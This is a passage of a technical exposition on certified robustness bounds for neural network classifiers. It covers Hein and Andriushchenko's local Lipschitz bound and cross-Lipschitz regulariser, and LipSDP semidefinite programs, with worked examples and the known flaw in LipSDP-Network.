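The slope rises steadily from 0 to 1, and it rises faster when α is larger. With their choice of α = 10, the slope is below 0.01 at z = −0.5 and above 0.99 at z = 0.5.

Now fix a rival class j and write v_i = w_ci − w_ji for the difference between the two output weights of neuron i. The gradient of f_c − f_j at a point y is the sum of the vectors v_i s_i u_i, where s_i = σ′(⟨u_i, y⟩) is the slope of neuron i at y. Its squared length is a sum over all pairs of neurons:

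‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖₂² = Σ_i Σ_m b_im s_i s_m, where b_im = v_i v_m ⟨u_i, u_m⟩.

Only the slopes depend on y; the coefficients b_im are fixed. Moving y at most R away from x changes ⟨u_i, y⟩ by at most R‖u_i‖, so the input to neuron i stays between ⟨u_i, x⟩ − R‖u_i‖ and ⟨u_i, x⟩ + R‖u_i‖. Because σ′ is increasing, the neuron's slope stays between its values at these two ends, l_i and h_i.

Each term of the double sum then has a simple upper bound. If b_im is positive, the term is largest when both slopes are as high as possible, which gives b_im h_i h_m. If b_im is negative, the term is largest when both slopes are as low as possible, which gives b_im l_i l_m. Adding these up gives the proposition:

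L_j(R)² ≤ Σ_i Σ_m [ max(b_im, 0) h_i h_m + min(b_im, 0) l_i l_m ].

The step for negative coefficients requires σ′ to be nonnegative. The proposition as printed assumes only that σ′ is increasing, but softplus satisfies both conditions.

The range of each slope is exact, but the sum can be too large because the bound takes the worst case of each term separately. It may use a neuron's highest slope in one term and its lowest in another, although the neuron has only one slope at any single point y.

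### Networks A and B

Networks A and B use ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But softplus approaches ReLU as α grows, and Weng and colleagues proved that the guarantee also holds for ReLU networks. The proposition therefore applies with a slope of 0 for neurons that stay off throughout the ball, 1 for neurons that stay on, and the range from 0 to 1 for neurons that can switch.

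Both hidden neurons of network A have an output weight of 1, and their input weights are 1 and −1, so b_11 = b_22 = 1 and b_12 = b_21 = −1. At x = 1 the first neuron is on and the second is off, and both stay that way while R is below 1. The bound on the constant is then 1, but the cap keeps the certified radius below 1 too. Once R exceeds 1, the ball contains points on both sides of zero, and either neuron can switch. The two positive terms then contribute 1 each, as if both neurons were on, and the two negative terms contribute 0, as if at least one were off. The sum is 2, so the bound is √2, and dividing the margin of 4 by √2 gives a certified radius of about 2.83.

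In network B the second output weight is −1, which makes all four coefficients equal to 1. At x = 3 the second neuron stays off for any R below 3, so only b_11 contributes and the bound is 1. The margin is 2, so any R from 2 up to 3 gives a certified radius of 2, which is the true distance. If R is above 3, all four terms contribute and the bound rises to 2.

| Certified radius | Network A | Network B |
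|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2 | 1 |
| SeqLip, or Combettes and Pesquet | 4 | 1 |
| Hein and Andriushchenko | 2.83 | 2 |
| True distance | 4 | 2 |

The local bound is exact on the network where every method that uses only the weights must fail. On network A it is looser than SeqLip, which uses one on-off pattern for the whole layer and so never treats a neuron as both on and off.

The pairwise bound can exceed the product bound. Take a ReLU network with two inputs and three hidden neurons whose incoming weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. Let all the v_i be 1, and let x be the origin, so every neuron can switch within the ball, however small it is. The three diagonal terms contribute 3, the pairs at 60° contribute 2, and the pair at 120° contributes nothing because its coefficients are negative, so the pairwise bound is √5, about 2.24. The product bound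 is √3 × √1.5, about 2.12, and the true constant is 2.

### Cost, and the trouble with depth

For a layer of 1,024 neurons, the double sum has about a million terms. The inner products between weight vectors are the same for every input and can be computed once. But the slopes vary with the input, and the sum has to be evaluated again for each input, rival class and R that the binary search tries. With nine rival classes and 20 search steps, that is roughly 190 million terms per image. A computer can do this quickly, but a global constant takes far less computation. It requires one spectral norm for the hidden layer and one row difference for each pair of classes, after which each radius takes only a few divisions.

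The bound takes much more computation when the network has more layers. Hein and Andriushchenko say that their technique works in principle for any number of layers, but that one would have to consider almost every path through the network separately. A path picks one neuron from each hidden layer, so a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons has about a million paths. The squared gradient norm then has a term for every *pair* of paths, which is more than a trillion terms. The slope ranges are also harder to find, because the inputs to the second layer are no longer linear in x and their ranges over the ball need a separate bound. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) later gave local bounds that work for deep networks and avoid the sum over paths.

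### Local and global radii compared

Hein and Andriushchenko measured the benefit of the local bound on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus neurons. They trained the networks on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some networks had no regulariser, which is a term or rule in training that discourages overly complicated solutions. They trained the others with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, with weight decay, which penalises large weights, or with their own cross-Lipschitz regulariser, which penalises steep differences between scores.

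For each test image, Hein and Andriushchenko computed one radius from the local bound and another from the global bound ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ ‖U‖, where w_c and w_j are the rows of output weights for the two classes and U is the matrix of hidden weights. The table gives the average of the global radius divided by the local one.

| Regulariser | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
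| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local radius was larger than the global radius in every case. It was only about 1.4 times as large on MNIST with no regulariser, but nearly 8 times as large on CIFAR10 with dropout. The paper's claim of guarantees "up to eight times better" comes from the CIFAR10 result.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of locality, because the global radius comes from a product of norms and the local one from a sum over pairs of neurons. These methods can give different results even when both bounds cover the whole input space. On network A, for instance, the pairwise sum gives √2 for any large ball, while the product gives 2. Separating the effect of locality from that of the bounding method would require the global radius from a tighter global bound, which the paper does not report.

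Hein and Andriushchenko argue that if global constants are this coarse with one hidden layer, they must be useless for deep networks. They did not test this, and Scaman and Virmaux's results on small networks suggest that the coarseness may come more from the product bound than from the global constant itself.

### The attack

Hein and Andriushchenko also looked for class-changing perturbations to see how tight their guarantees were. Their attack replaces each score with its linear approximation at x. For a rival class j, let G be the gradient of f_c − f_j at x. The attack looks for the smallest δ such that f_c(x) − f_j(x) + ⟨G, δ⟩ ≤ 0 and every pixel of x + δ is between 0 and 1.

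Without limits on the pixels, the best Euclidean perturbation points along −G. When the limits apply, each pixel i moves by −t G_i or to its limit in that direction, whichever is the smaller change. The number t is the same for all pixels and is the only unknown. It can be found in time proportional to d log d for d pixels by sorting them by the value of t at which each reaches its limit.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.3 and 0.8, the gap is 1 and G = (2, 1). Without limits on pixel values, the solution lowers the pixels by 0.4 and 0.2, but the first pixel can fall by only 0.3. Cutting its change to 0.3 would reduce the gap by only 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. The attack instead lowers the first pixel by 0.3 and the second by 0.4, which closes the gap exactly with a perturbation of length 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko write that the main existing attacks clipped their results to the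 valid range afterwards, although one reviewer of their paper replied that some earlier attacks had already built the limits in.

This procedure finds the smallest perturbation for a linear classifier, but the linear model only approximates a network, so its solution may fall short of the decision boundary or overshoot it. Hein and Andriushchenko use binary search to adjust the gap to be closed in the linear model until the perturbed image lies on the boundary. They repeat this for the rival classes and keep the smallest perturbation.

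For the neural networks, Hein and Andriushchenko plot the average attack distances and average guarantees without printing the figures, and say only that the two are "not too far away" from each other. They do give attack distances for single images. For one handwritten 1, the distance was 1.2 for the network with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the cross-Lipschitz regulariser. Without the certified radii for the same image, we cannot tell from these distances how tight the bound is.

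The attack is also fairly weak because it uses only the gradient at the original image. If the gradient changes direction on the way to the boundary, an attack that recomputes it could find a shorter perturbation, so the true distance could be well below the attack distance.

### The cross-Lipschitz regulariser

By the theorem, a classifier gets large certified radii if its score gaps are wide and the gradients of those gaps are small. Ordinary training already widens the gaps. The usual cross-entropy loss for an input of class y is

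log(1 + Σ_{k ≠ y} e^(f_k(x) − f_y(x))),

which falls as the correct score pulls ahead of the others. Hein and Andriushchenko add a penalty for steep score differences. For n training points x_1, …, x_n and K classes, it is

Ω = (1 / (nK²)) Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂²,

where l and m run over all the classes. Training minimises the average loss plus λΩ, and the number λ sets how much weight the penalty gets.

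Adding the same function to every score changes neither the loss nor the penalty, because both depend only on differences between scores. Hein and Andriushchenko see this as the main advantage over earlier work by Cisse and colleagues, who push the network's global Lipschitz constant below 1. This constraint rules out steep scores even when they rise and fall together, which doesn't affect the prediction.

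The penalty alone cannot certify robustness, because the theorem requires the largest gradient in a ball around the test input and the penalty measures gradients only at the training points. Suppose the score gap is cos(2πkx) for some positive whole number k, and the training points are the whole numbers. At each training point the gap is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero, but the class changes at a distance of 1/(4k), which approaches zero as k grows. A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, but only a separate calculation, such as the one in Proposition 2.2, can rule it out.

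The reviewer who commented on earlier attacks also reported finding adversarial examples where the gradient was small, and wondered whether ℓp norms measure visual similarity poorly. That may be true, but the theorem allows a simpler explanation, since the gradient can be small at x and large a short distance away.

*Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) lists the regulariser among heuristic defences, which it describes as effective only against small perturbations and vulnerable to larger or new attacks. This criticism covers the whole group and is not based on a test of the regulariser itself. It is a fair criticism of the regulariser as a training method, but it does not affect certificates computed after training.

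### Results with the regulariser

On MNIST, cross-Lipschitz networks had larger attack distances and larger guarantees than networks with dropout or weight decay, and their test error was similar or better. Hein and Andriushchenko repeated the comparison with two changes to the training data. They were surprised that randomly rotating and cropping the images did not make the networks more robust. Replacing half of each training batch with adversarial images improved both the attack distances and the guarantees.

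The perturbed images also looked different depending on the regularizer. To change the cross-Lipschitz network's prediction for the handwritten 1, the attack had to turn the image into something about halfway between a 1 and an 8. The network then classified it as an 8, which Hein and Andriushchenko regard as correct. With dropout or weight decay, the perturbed image was still clearly a 1.

On CIFAR10 with randomly altered training images, the cross-Lipschitz networks did well on test error and attack distance, but their guarantees were not significantly better than those of the other networks. Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that a network with one hidden layer is too weak for this dataset. On a third dataset, German traffic signs in 43 classes, dropout predicted significantly better than the cross-Lipschitz regulariser, with similar attack distances but slightly smaller guarantees.

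Hein and Andriushchenko also applied the theorem and the regulariser to kernel classifiers, for which the paper does print averages. The score of a kernel classifier is a weighted sum over the training points. They use the Gaussian kernel, in which the contribution of a training point at distance D from the input is proportional to e^(−γD²), for a constant γ, so more distant points contribute less. The squared gradient norm is again a double sum, here over pairs of training points, and they again bound each term separately over the ball. MNIST has 60,000 training images and so 3.6 billion pairs, and the calculation took so much computation that they could run it only for the best setting of each method.

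| Kernel classifier on MNIST | Test error | Average attack distance | Average guarantee | Distance / guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 | 65 |
| Standard regulariser | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 | 33 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 | 69 |

Hein and Andriushchenko say that the kernel bound is not very tight because it treats each term separately. The attack distances are 33 to 69 times the guarantees, a gap wide enough that the two measures can rank classifiers' robustness differently. Replacing the standard regulariser with the cross-Lipschitz one raised the average attack distance by 63% but lowered the average guarantee by 22%.

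The last experiment used 32-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR10. Compared with dropout and weight decay, the cross-Lipschitz regulariser increased the attack distances by a factor of 2 to 3. The test error was slightly worse, and training took about ten times as long because the software had to compute the gradients of the scores with respect to the input. Proposition 2.2 does not cover networks this deep, so the attack distances could not be compared with guarantees, which makes the result hard to interpret. The regulariser flattens the score differences at the training images, and the attack's direction depends on the gradient at the starting image. If the flattening carries over to test images and makes that gradient a poor guide to the nearest boundary, the attack distance will grow even if the boundary has not moved.

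## LipSDP: Fazlyab and colleagues' semidefinite program

Hein and Andriushchenko's sum over pairs of neurons becomes unmanageable beyond one hidden layer. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which bounds the global Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. LipSDP handles any number of layers in a single optimisation problem, but it goes back to using only the weights. This problem is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the variables must have no positive eigenvalue.

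The idea comes from control theory. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) dates it to the 1960s, when engineers began replacing troublesome parts of a system, such as nonlinear components, with quadratic inequalities that the parts' inputs and outputs always satisfy. Anything that follows from the inequalities is true of the real system. In a neural network, the troublesome parts are the activation functions.

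### One neuron

Feed two different inputs to a network and look at a single ReLU neuron. Let a be the difference between the two numbers that enter the neuron, and s the difference between the two numbers that leave it. ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, so s lies somewhere between 0 and a. One inequality expresses this for positive and negative a alike:

s(a − s) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds exactly when s = d·a for some d between 0 and 1, where d is the average slope of ReLU between the two points.

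Fazlyab and colleagues call an activation slope-restricted if its slopes all lie between α and β. The corresponding inequality is (s − αa)(βa − s) ≥ 0. GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU, have negative slopes for some inputs, although Fazlyab and colleagues write that all activation functions used in deep learning are slope-restricted with α at least 0. The inequality does not cover activations that mix several neurons, such as MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints* derives separate inequalities for these.

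A layer has one such inequality per neuron. LipSDP gives neuron i a multiplier t_i, which can be any number that is not negative, and adds the inequalities up:

2 Σ_i t_i s_i (a_i − s_i) ≥ 0.

The factor of 2 only makes the matrix below tidier. The multipliers are the variables of the optimisation problem.

### One hidden layer

Consider the network f(x) = W_2 ReLU(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 and two inputs that differ by δ. The inputs to the hidden neurons differ by a = W_1 δ, and the outputs of the network differ by W_2 s. A number L is therefore a valid Lipschitz bound if ‖W_2 s‖² ≤ L²‖δ‖² for every δ and s that the network can produce. Writing ρ for L², LipSDP looks for multipliers that satisfy

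‖W_2 s‖² − ρ‖δ‖² + 2 Σ_i t_i s_i (a_i − s_i) ≤ 0 for all vectors δ and s.

For any δ and s that come from the network, the sum over neurons is at least zero. The first two terms must therefore add up to at most zero, which is the Lipschitz condition.

The inequality has to hold even for vectors s that no pair of inputs can produce. This makes the condition stricter than necessary, but it also makes it easy to check. The left-hand side is a quadratic form in δ and s, and a quadratic form is never positive exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. With T for the diagonal matrix of multipliers, and a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, the condition is

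M(ρ, T) = [ −ρI, W_1ᵀT ; TW_1, W_2ᵀW_2 − 2T ] ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that there is no positive eigenvalue. The unknowns ρ and T appear only linearly, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program and a solver can find the global minimum. The bound is then L = √ρ.

Any ρ and T that satisfy the matrix inequality give a sound bound, so stopping the solver early only makes the bound larger. But solvers satisfy the inequality only up to a small numerical tolerance, so a strict certificate needs a final check of the eigenvalues.

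### Solving it for networks A and B

Both networks are small enough that we can solve their semidefinite programs by hand. Swapping the two hidden neurons and reversing the sign of δ leaves each program unchanged. Averaging a solution with its mirror image therefore gives another solution with the same ρ and equal multipliers, so we can use a single multiplier t for both neurons.

The inputs to the hidden neurons change by δ and −δ. Write p = s_1 + s_2 and q = s_1 − s_2. The output of network A changes by p, and the left-hand side of the condition becomes

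(1 − t)p² − t(q − δ)² + (t − ρ)δ².

This is never positive if and only if t ≥ 1 and ρ ≥ t. The smallest possible ρ is 1, reached at t = 1, so LipSDP finds the true constant of 1 and certifies the full distance of 4.

The output of network B changes by q instead, and the left-hand side becomes

(1 − t)q² + 2tδq − ρδ² − tp².

If t is 1 or less, a large q makes this positive whatever the value of ρ. If t is greater than 1, the worst case is q = tδ/(t − 1) with p = 0, and the condition reduces to ρ ≥ t²/(t − 1). The right-hand side is smallest at t = 2, where it equals 4. LipSDP therefore gives a constant of 2 and a certified radius of 1, no better than the product bound.

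### Why the biases drop out

LipSDP can't give a bound below 2 for network B because it doesn't use the biases. It works with differences between two inputs, so the bias b_1 cancels in (W_1 x + b_1) − (W_1 y + b_1). The program is therefore the same for every choice of biases, and its bound must hold for the worst choice, which gives network B a slope of 2.

Kuang and colleagues argue that this affects semidefinite bounds in general. For their family of d neurons with alternating weights, LipSDP gives d/2 regardless of the biases. This is exact for the worst-case biases, but the true Lipschitz constant is zero when all the biases are equal. They expect this effect to inflate the bound by a factor of up to order d for a layer of d ReLU or tanh neurons, and these factors to multiply across successive layers.

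One can also say how far any method of this kind could get. The inequality for a neuron allows s_i = d_i a_i with any d_i between 0 and 1, and nothing links the choices of different neurons. Even perfect use of these inequalities could therefore only give the largest norm of W_2 D W_1 over all diagonal matrices D with entries between 0 and 1. A norm is a convex function, so it is largest at a corner, where every entry is 0 or 1. This is the maximum over activation patterns from the discussion of SeqLip, and it leads to

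true constant ≤ maximum over activation patterns ≤ LipSDP.

The gap on the left comes from patterns that no input produces. Network B has such a gap. So does the neuron that is never on, for which LipSDP still returns a million. The gap on the right arises because LipSDP uses only a weighted sum of the inequalities, which carries less information than the separate inequalities.

As in Hein and Andriushchenko's bound, biases become useful inside a small ball, because one can narrow the slope range of every neuron that cannot switch there. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) addresses this local problem, and its code is called LipSDP-Local.

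### Deeper networks

For a network with weight matrices W_1 to W_m, let δ_0 be the difference between the inputs and δ_k the difference between the outputs of hidden layer k. The neurons of layer k then receive inputs that differ by W_k δ_{k−1}. Each hidden layer has its own diagonal matrix of multipliers T_k, and the condition becomes

‖W_m δ_{m−1}‖² − ρ‖δ_0‖² + 2 Σ_k δ_kᵀ T_k (W_k δ_{k−1} − δ_k) ≤ 0 for all δ_0, …, δ_{m−1},

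where k runs over the hidden layers. With two hidden layers, the matrix of this quadratic form is

[ −ρI, W_1ᵀT_1, 0 ; T_1W_1, −2T_1, W_2ᵀT_2 ; 0, T_2W_2, W_3ᵀW_3 − 2T_2 ].

The blocks of zeros appear because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. The matrix still has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so it grows with both the width and the depth of the network.

The product bound corresponds to one particular choice of multipliers, as Syed and Hu point out. Give every neuron in layer k the same multiplier, equal to the product of the squared norms of all later weight matrices. For one hidden layer this means t = ‖W_2‖². Since ‖W_2 s‖² is at most t‖s‖², the left-hand side of the condition is at most

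t‖s‖² + 2t⟨s, a − s⟩ − ρ‖δ‖² = t‖a‖² − t‖s − a‖² − ρ‖δ‖².

This is never positive when ρ = ‖W_1‖²‖W_2‖², because ‖a‖ is at most ‖W_1‖‖δ‖. Repeating the step layer by layer proves the same for deeper networks. The minimum over all multipliers therefore never exceeds the product bound.

### The three variants

Fazlyab and colleagues describe three versions, which differ in the form of T. LipSDP-Neuron is the program derived above, with one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for all the neurons in a layer, so it has fewer variables and a bound at least as large. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, in the same layer or in different ones, which gives about n²/2 variables for n hidden neurons. They present it as the most accurate of the three.

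The benefit of separate multipliers is easy to see in a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output. Let u_i be the incoming weight of neuron i and w_i its outgoing weight. Minimising over the multipliers by hand gives

LipSDP-Neuron: ½ (Σ_i |w_i u_i| + |Σ_i w_i u_i|)

LipSDP-Layer: ½ (‖w‖ ‖u‖ + |Σ_i w_i u_i|).

The first formula is the maximum over activation patterns, so adding up the inequalities does not loosen the bound for these networks. The second is Combettes and Pesquet's bound for the same network.

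Only the first formula is unaffected by bad scaling, because multiplying u_i by 10 and dividing w_i by 10 does not change w_i u_i. On the badly scaled copy of network A, with weights (10, −1) and (0.1, 1), LipSDP-Neuron still gives 1, while LipSDP-Layer gives 5.05. Kuang and colleagues state that LipSDP-Neuron adapts to any such rescaling of a ReLU network and LipSDP-Layer does not.

LipSDP-Neuron can also be exact with more than one input. In the earlier example of three neurons whose weight vectors point at 0°, 60° and 120°, the pairwise bound was 2.24 and the product bound was 2.12. LipSDP-Neuron with multipliers of 4, 2 and 4 gives a bound of 2, which is the true constant.

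### The error behind LipSDP-Network

LipSDP-Network is not sound. It can return a number below the true Lipschitz constant, because the lemma that justifies its extra multipliers is false.

The lemma builds on the fact that all neurons use the same activation function. For a single input to the network, suppose two neurons receive z_1 and z_2. The points (z_1, ReLU(z_1)) and (z_2, ReLU(z_2)) lie on the same curve, so the line through them has a slope between 0 and 1. This is true, and it links the two neurons. But a Lipschitz bound compares two inputs to the network, so the lemma needs a link between the *changes* in the two neurons. It claims that

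(s_1 − s_2)((a_1 − a_2) − (s_1 − s_2)) ≥ 0.

This can fail for the function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). It is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 changes the input of both neurons by 1. The first neuron's output rises from 0 to 1, while the second's stays at 0. The left-hand side is then 1 × (0 − 1) = −1.

The error carries through to the bound. Here W_1 is the column (1, 1) and W_2 is the row (1, −1). LipSDP-Network allows the multiplier matrix

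T = ½ (1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1),

which has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. With this choice TW_1 = 0, because the two incoming weights are equal, and W_2ᵀW_2 − 2T = 0. The only block of M(ρ, T) that remains is −ρ, which is never positive, so the matrix inequality holds for every ρ down to zero. The theorem would then "certify" a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a function that rises by 1, and with it an unlimited certified radius. LipSDP-Neuron gives the correct value of 1.

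The faulty step is in the proof of the lemma. Fazlyab and colleagues first prove a version for an activation φ with φ(0) = 0, applied to every neuron. To extend it from values to changes in values, they fix each neuron's starting point z and define a shifted function, φ(z + h) − φ(z), which gives the change in output when the input changes by h. Each shifted function is slope-restricted and is zero at h = 0, so they apply the first version to all of them together. But that version requires the same function in every neuron, and neurons with different starting points have different shifted functions. In the example, the first neuron starts at 0 and has the shifted function ReLU(h), while the second starts at −1 and has ReLU(h − 1). At h = 1 these equal 1 and 0, and no line with slope between 0 and 1 can connect the points (1, 1) and (1, 0), because one is directly above the other.

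Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, published the correction. Their counterexample is a network with two tanh neurons, tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which follows the cosine curve between −π/2 and π/2 to within 0.0843. Its steepest slope is about 0.93, but the coupled program accepts any positive constant, however small. The structure is the same as in the ReLU example, with equal incoming weights, opposite outgoing weights and different biases. They also disprove the lemma directly with two input vectors to a pair of ReLU neurons. (They print −2 for the expression that should not be negative. The vectors they give lead to −3, which disproves the lemma just as well.)

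Pauli and colleagues then restate the theorem for a diagonal T. Its proof needs only the inequality for each neuron separately, which holds wherever the neuron starts because s always lies between 0 and a. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer therefore remain valid for any number of layers. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) also states LipSDP with a diagonal T, specifically to avoid the counterexamples.

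The error spread to later work before the correction was widely known. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split LipSDP's large matrix inequality into smaller ones and offered a setting that couples neighbouring neurons to tighten the bound. Three of them had also worked on LipSDP. In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledge the counterexample and the amendment to the original claim, and say that in general only the version without coupling certifies the constant. Their decomposition still works.

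Pairs of neurons can be coupled correctly. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove that the changes in any two ReLU neurons satisfy

(a_1 − a_2)² + 2 s_1 s_2 ≥ 0.

If a_1 and a_2 have the same sign, so do s_1 and s_2, and both terms are at least zero. If the signs differ, then a_1 a_2 ≤ s_1 s_2 ≤ 0, so the left-hand side is at least a_1² + a_2².

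This inequality follows from the separate ones, so it rules out no further changes. It can still help by recovering some of the information lost in the weighted sum. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also describe every valid quadratic inequality for the changes in n ReLU neurons, and on a simple example network the full set gives a smaller bound than the separate inequalities alone. But the description involves 4ⁿ conditions, so in practice one has to pick a manageable subset. None of these inequalities uses the biases, and none could bring the bound for network B below 2.

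### Comparison with earlier bounds

Fazlyab and colleagues compared the methods on networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST to a test accuracy above 97%. LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than Combettes and Pesquet's method and SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues plot the results but do not list the values.

LipSDP-Neuron's sound bound was lower than the value from SeqLip's greedy version, even though the greedy version can return a value that is too low. The advantage must come from depth, because LipSDP-Neuron cannot give a tighter bound than exact SeqLip on a single hidden layer. In deeper networks, LipSDP chooses all the multipliers together, whereas SeqLip handles each activation layer separately.

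Fazlyab and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers, some with ReLU and others with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs. At the same test accuracy of 97%, the leaky ReLU networks had larger Lipschitz bounds. These are upper bounds on separately trained networks, so the true constants may not differ in the same way.

### Is the bound nearly exact?

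Fazlyab and colleagues make a bolder claim, that on MNIST networks their upper bounds "almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constant". Their evidence is that these bounds are close to what they call the naive lower bound, which they take from earlier work. It is ‖W_m ⋯ W_2 W_1‖, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices.

For ReLU networks, this quantity is the constant that the network would have if every neuron were on at every input. If some region of inputs turns every neuron on, the network has that slope there, so the quantity is a valid lower bound on the true constant. Otherwise, it may not be. In network B, for example, no input turns on both neurons, and the quantity is 1 + 1 = 2 while the true constant is 1.

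| | Network A | A, badly scaled | Network B | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive lower bound | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| LipSDP-Network (not sound) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 1 | 5.05 | 2 | 1 |
| Product bound | 2 | 10.1 | 2 | 2 |
| True constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

LipSDP's bound is never smaller than the naive lower bound. The identity function has slope 1 everywhere, so it satisfies all of LipSDP's inequalities. LipSDP's bound must therefore also hold for the network with its activations removed, which is linear and has Lipschitz constant ‖W_m ⋯ W_1‖.

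When the two numbers are close, LipSDP is close to the smallest value it could return for those weights. The maximum over activation patterns also lies between them, so adding up the inequalities has loosened the bound very little. Their closeness doesn't show, however, how far the true constant lies below both numbers. On network B, the two numbers are equal, and both are twice the true constant. For a trained network, the norm of the derivative at an actual input, or the largest such norm over many inputs, would be a valid lower bound on the true constant.

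The paper makes a similar claim for LipSDP-Network, whose values almost coincide with the naive lower bound in numerical experiments. This agreement is even weaker evidence, because LipSDP-Network can fall below the true constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), LipSDP-Network and the naive lower bound both give 0, although the true constant is 1.

### Computing time

Fazlyab and colleagues solved the programs with MOSEK, a commercial solver, on a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory. For networks with one hidden layer, they report these times in seconds:

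| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.22 | 2.85 |
| 1,000 | 27.91 | 17.88 |
| 1,500 | 82.12 | 58.61 |
| 2,000 | 200.88 | 146.09 |
| 3,000 | 734.63 | 473.25 |

Doubling the number of neurons from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplies the time by about 9 for LipSDP-Neuron and 8 for LipSDP-Layer, roughly cubic growth. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier in these networks, compared with up to 3,000 for LipSDP-Neuron, but takes only about a third less time at the largest size. Both methods have to handle a matrix of the same size.

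LipSDP-Network was slower still. On a network with 100 hidden neurons and random weights, Fazlyab and colleagues added couplings between random pairs of neurons and found that the running time grew quadratically with the number of coupled neurons. They judged this variant intractable "for even modestly large networks", so the false lemma had little practical effect on the method.

For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces, bound each piece with LipSDP and multiply the results. This gives a valid bound for the same reason as the product bound, and different processors can work on different pieces. The next table gives times in seconds for networks with 100 neurons per layer, split into pieces of five layers.

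| Hidden layers | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.33 | 3.41 |
| 50 | 87.45 | 25.88 |
| 100 | 135.85 | 40.39 |
| 500 | 707.56 | 216.49 |

The largest of these networks has 50,000 hidden neurons, and LipSDP-Neuron bounds its Lipschitz constant in about 12 minutes. Beyond 100 layers, the time grows roughly in proportion to depth.

The running times don't show how tight the bounds are, and cutting the network into pieces brings back the weakness of the product bound at every cut. If LipSDP overestimated the constant of each piece by only 10%, the errors of 100 pieces would multiply to a factor of almost 14,000. The bound would be even looser if the directions that neighbouring pieces stretch most didn't line up.

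Bounds computed by splitting a network into pieces can still be far tighter than the plain product bound. In a separate test, Fazlyab and colleagues split a 100-layer network with random weights into six-layer pieces. Kuang and colleagues read from the plot that the product bound is more than 10²⁰ times too large. Both bounds may still be useless for certification at that depth, since a bound 10²⁰ times smaller than another can still be enormous. Researchers have since worked on faster solvers and finer decompositions to try to avoid splitting the network this way.

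### Robust training and certified radii

Fazlyab and colleagues used LipSDP to study two training methods for making networks robust. PGD-Train trains on images perturbed by projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps to increase the network's error. LP-Train, from Kolter and Wong, uses linear programming to compute a proven upper bound on the worst error within a set of perturbations, and trains the network to minimise that bound. Both methods take a parameter ε, the largest ℓ∞ perturbation to guard against.

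On MNIST networks with one hidden layer and at least 95% accuracy, both methods led to lower Lipschitz bounds than ordinary training. In a second test, Fazlyab and colleagues raised ε step by step on networks with 50 hidden neurons, and test accuracy and the Lipschitz bound fell together.

The paper's histograms of certified radii are more informative than its Lipschitz bounds, because training that lowers the bound can also shrink the margins, so the radii may not grow. The histograms cover every correctly classified MNIST test image, for networks with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 20 neurons and a test accuracy of 97%. Fazlyab and colleagues compute the radii with the whole-vector formula and convert them from the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ∞ norm. They describe the guarantees as non-vacuous but do not report averages or compare them with attacks.

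Running LipSDP on each score difference separately can certify a larger radius than the whole-vector formula. For each pair of classes, the last weight matrix is replaced with the difference between its rows for those classes. The multipliers and ρ from the whole-vector program satisfy the new matrix inequality when doubled, so the optimal Lipschitz bound for each pair is at most √2 L, and often smaller. The drawback is that ten classes require solving 45 programs instead of one.

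Converting to ℓ∞ weakens the certificate much more, because it divides every radius by √d, which is 28 for MNIST. For an image with a margin of 10, ECLipsE's bound of 17.88 for the MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.40 but an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.014, which is less than four of the 255 steps between black and white.

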